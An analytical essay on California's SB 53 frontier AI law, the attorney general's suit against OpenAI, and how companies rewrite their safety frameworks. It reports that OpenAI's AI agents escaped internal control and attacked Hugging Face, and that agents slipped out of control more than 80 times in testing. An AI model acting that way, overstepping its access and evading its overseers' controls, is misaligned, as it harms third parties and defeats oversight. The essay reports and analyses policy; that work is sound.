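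After the legislature passed the bill in September 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's office issued a press release that made the rule sound broader. It gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report, but amendments earlier that month had already limited loss of control to cases that killed or injured someone. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack.

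Most of what the public knows about the attack comes from OpenAI and from investigators it chose to let in. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated. Their report was still far more informative than an official one might have been. According to Arnold and Llerena, the state laws require official reports to include little more than the date and a brief summary.

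The state might have learned more from the confidential summaries of risk from internal use, since the models were inside OpenAI when they escaped. But the statute, as quoted in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, requires a summary of "any assessment" the company has made, so a company that makes none has nothing to summarize. Its framework must at least explain how it handles internal risks, but that leaves much to the company's discretion. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests covering what the model can do, how the company uses it, what safeguards apply and who is in charge of them. A list like this would make it harder to file an empty summary, though the public still wouldn't see it.

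It is unclear how many incidents companies have reported to California, and the first annual digest isn't due until January 2027. Several companies' frameworks are public, but SB 53 doesn't assign an outside auditor to check whether the companies follow them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

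That month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security. It also wanted stronger controls to keep models from getting around internal security. Both would be real additions to SB 53, though OpenAI proposed them after problems of its own had shown they were needed. But a duty to monitor would not by itself require developers to tell the state what they find.

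### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16.

The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 might still matter in the case, but it is not the main basis for the suit.

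The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, although SB 53 allows up to $1 million. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one, as a separate violation.

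But the older laws offer remedies that matter more than the fine. A court can order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, while SB 53 allows only civil penalties. Under those laws, the state also doesn't have to show that the attack fitted one of SB 53's narrow definitions.

Part of the suit seems to apply the codification argument through an older law. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested models under strict controls, and then "failed to comply with its own internal policies." If that argument succeeds, companies' safety promises will be enforceable in California even where SB 53 doesn't apply, but if it fails, SB 53 will look more necessary.

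The state also alleges that OpenAI withheld information by answering subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (quoted in Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and published detailed reports, and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory had found (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

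No court has ruled on the state's claims, but if they are true, OpenAI was withholding details from an investigator within weeks of calling for a stronger transparency law. How a company answers unwelcome questions is better evidence of its attitude to transparency than the bills it endorses.

More cases may follow. Cheng (2026) reports in *Rob Bonta* that the attorney general's team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. According to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain, Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists." To enforce SB 53, his office needs people who can tell whether a company followed a technical document.

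### Was it regulatory capture?

In October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He was responding to Jack Clark's essay about his fear of where AI was heading. Sacks said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

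Clark said he found the attack perplexing. Dario Amodei replied that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic later listed this exemption among its reasons for supporting the law.

Sacks's claim about responsibility is easy to doubt. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, Anthropic endorsed it eight months after Wiener introduced it, and most state AI bills don't concern frontier models. The claim about start-ups is also weak. A company trying to burden small competitors would want low thresholds, but Anthropic's federal plan of June 2026 would also exempt companies that neither earn nor spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI. The opponents of SB 53 asked for it to cover developers of any size.

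Amodei's point about the threshold doesn't rebut every version of the accusation. Anthropic also competes with Meta, Google and xAI, which the law does cover, and it might gain if they had to adopt procedures it already had. But a few weeks of paperwork would do little to hold back companies of that size. The threshold also doesn't rule out Anthropic supporting heavier rules later, which it could absorb more easily than a company that had just crossed the threshold.

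Companies can also capture a law by weakening it until it hardly constrains them. The dispute overlooked this kind of capture, though there is better evidence for it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened SB 53, and the late amendments removed the audits that might have caught a company breaking its framework. Companies that never endorsed the bill benefited most, though Anthropic had itself asked for lighter duties in 2024, including a longer deadline for reporting incidents.

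A weak law can also become an excuse for not passing a stronger one. When Mission Local asked Newsom's office about the Hugging Face attack and his veto of SB 1047, a spokesperson pointed out that he had signed SB 53. But SB 53 didn't settle the matter, even if companies hoped it would. Illinois still added audits, and the Massachusetts Senate voted for outside evaluations.

### Endorsing what companies already did

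In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. In May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, made another set at an international summit in Seoul. The table compares both sets with SB 53.

| Subject | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not promised | Publish one by February 2025 | Publish one and follow it |
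| Report on new models | Publish abilities and limits | General promise of transparency | Publish by the day of release |
| Tests for severe risks | Yes, including outside testers | Yes | Describe an approach and follow it |
| Halting when risks are too high | Not promised | Do not develop or deploy the model | No rule |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes | Describe an approach and follow it |
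| Telling the government about dangers | Share information, with no deadline | Share information, with no deadline | Report a few kinds of incident within 15 days |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Not promised | Not promised | Usually every three months, in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Not promised | Not promised | Yes, for some staff |

Companies that endorsed SB 53 had already promised much of what it requires. The law adds a deadline for reporting incidents, internal-use summaries and protection for whistleblowers. It requires less on testing and halting than companies had promised voluntarily.

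Companies did not always do what they had promised. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first in 2024. Meta followed in February 2025, just before the Seoul deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it that August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published the model's safety documentation weeks later. SB 53 would have changed little for Anthropic and rather more for xAI and Google.

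Anthropic had the least to change and was the only one of these companies to endorse the bill before it passed. This is consistent with the suspicion that companies support laws that require nothing new of them, as is CSIS's finding that the states' more ambitious bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

The suspicion explains later endorsements less well. When Anthropic backed annual audits in Illinois and evaluations every 120 days in Massachusetts, it accepted outside checks that it could not simply rewrite or skip. OpenAI's later support for the Illinois audit was similar. These endorsements are more informative than any statement about SB 53 because the companies stood to lose some control.

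### Who can rewrite the promise?

The Seoul commitments included a promise to halt when a company couldn't keep risks below its own thresholds. SB 53 left that promise voluntary, and companies have since backed away from it. KQED reported in July 2026 that the Future of Life Institute's most recent AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain red lines.

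Anthropic's retreat was the most striking because it had supported regulation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version took effect on February 24, 2026, less than two months after SB 53 did, and dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The case for the change is reasonable. If one careful company stops and its rivals carry on, less careful developers will build the most capable models, and the public may be no safer. An honest statement that a company might continue is also more useful than a pledge it would abandon under pressure. But a pledge to pause is meant to bind the company when pausing would put it at a disadvantage, as it would in a race with close competitors.

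OpenAI had made a comparable change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would have to announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind similarly said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Each company reserved the right to be less careful because of its rivals, which is the problem that rules applying equally to all developers should solve.

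SB 53 allows a large developer to weaken its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. As the law is worded, a company could drop a test on March 1, release a model on March 5 and publish the change and its justification on March 30. Legislators could close this gap by requiring companies to publish a weaker framework before it takes effect, and perhaps by keeping the old one in force for models already in training.

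A company can also leave its strongest promises out of the framework it publishes under SB 53, which is the one the act requires it to follow. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law. Even if Anthropic had not dropped its pledge to pause, California might not have been able to fine the company for breaking it, though the state could still have argued that the company had misled the public.

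The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests that a company may not need to change its framework if it can explain in a model's safety report that the framework never meant what critics thought.

### Scoring the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent study, scored companies' frameworks against a common standard, using dozens of criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The best framework met only about a third of the standard. A framework that combined the best practice any company had adopted on each criterion would have met about half, so companies could improve a good deal by copying each other.

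Scores like these could help a regulator, because SB 53 sets no standard of its own. But they measure only what a company has written. OpenAI would have received credit for the safeguards described in its framework whether or not it applied them to GPT-5.3-Codex, and a company can add promises to raise its score, then remove them a year later.

The Future of Life Institute's index is also meant to cover conduct. Outside experts grade each company on dozens of indicators, using public documents and the company's answers to a survey. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic, the company that endorsed SB 53, received the highest grade, but it was only a C+. xAI and Meta each received a D.

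The Future of Life Institute's index is less reliable on lobbying. The institute backed SB 53 and commissions the grades, so a company may score better on policy partly by agreeing with the institute. The index also depends on what companies say in public. The institute records no public stance on SB 53 for OpenAI or Meta, while Tran writes that both lobbied against it. Both accounts could be true, since a company can oppose a bill in private meetings without taking a public position.

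The institute also treats trade associations inconsistently. It lists TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google's name and attributes CCIA's opposition to New York's RAISE Act to Meta. But CCIA also formally opposed SB 53 unless amended, and the institute doesn't count that against Meta.
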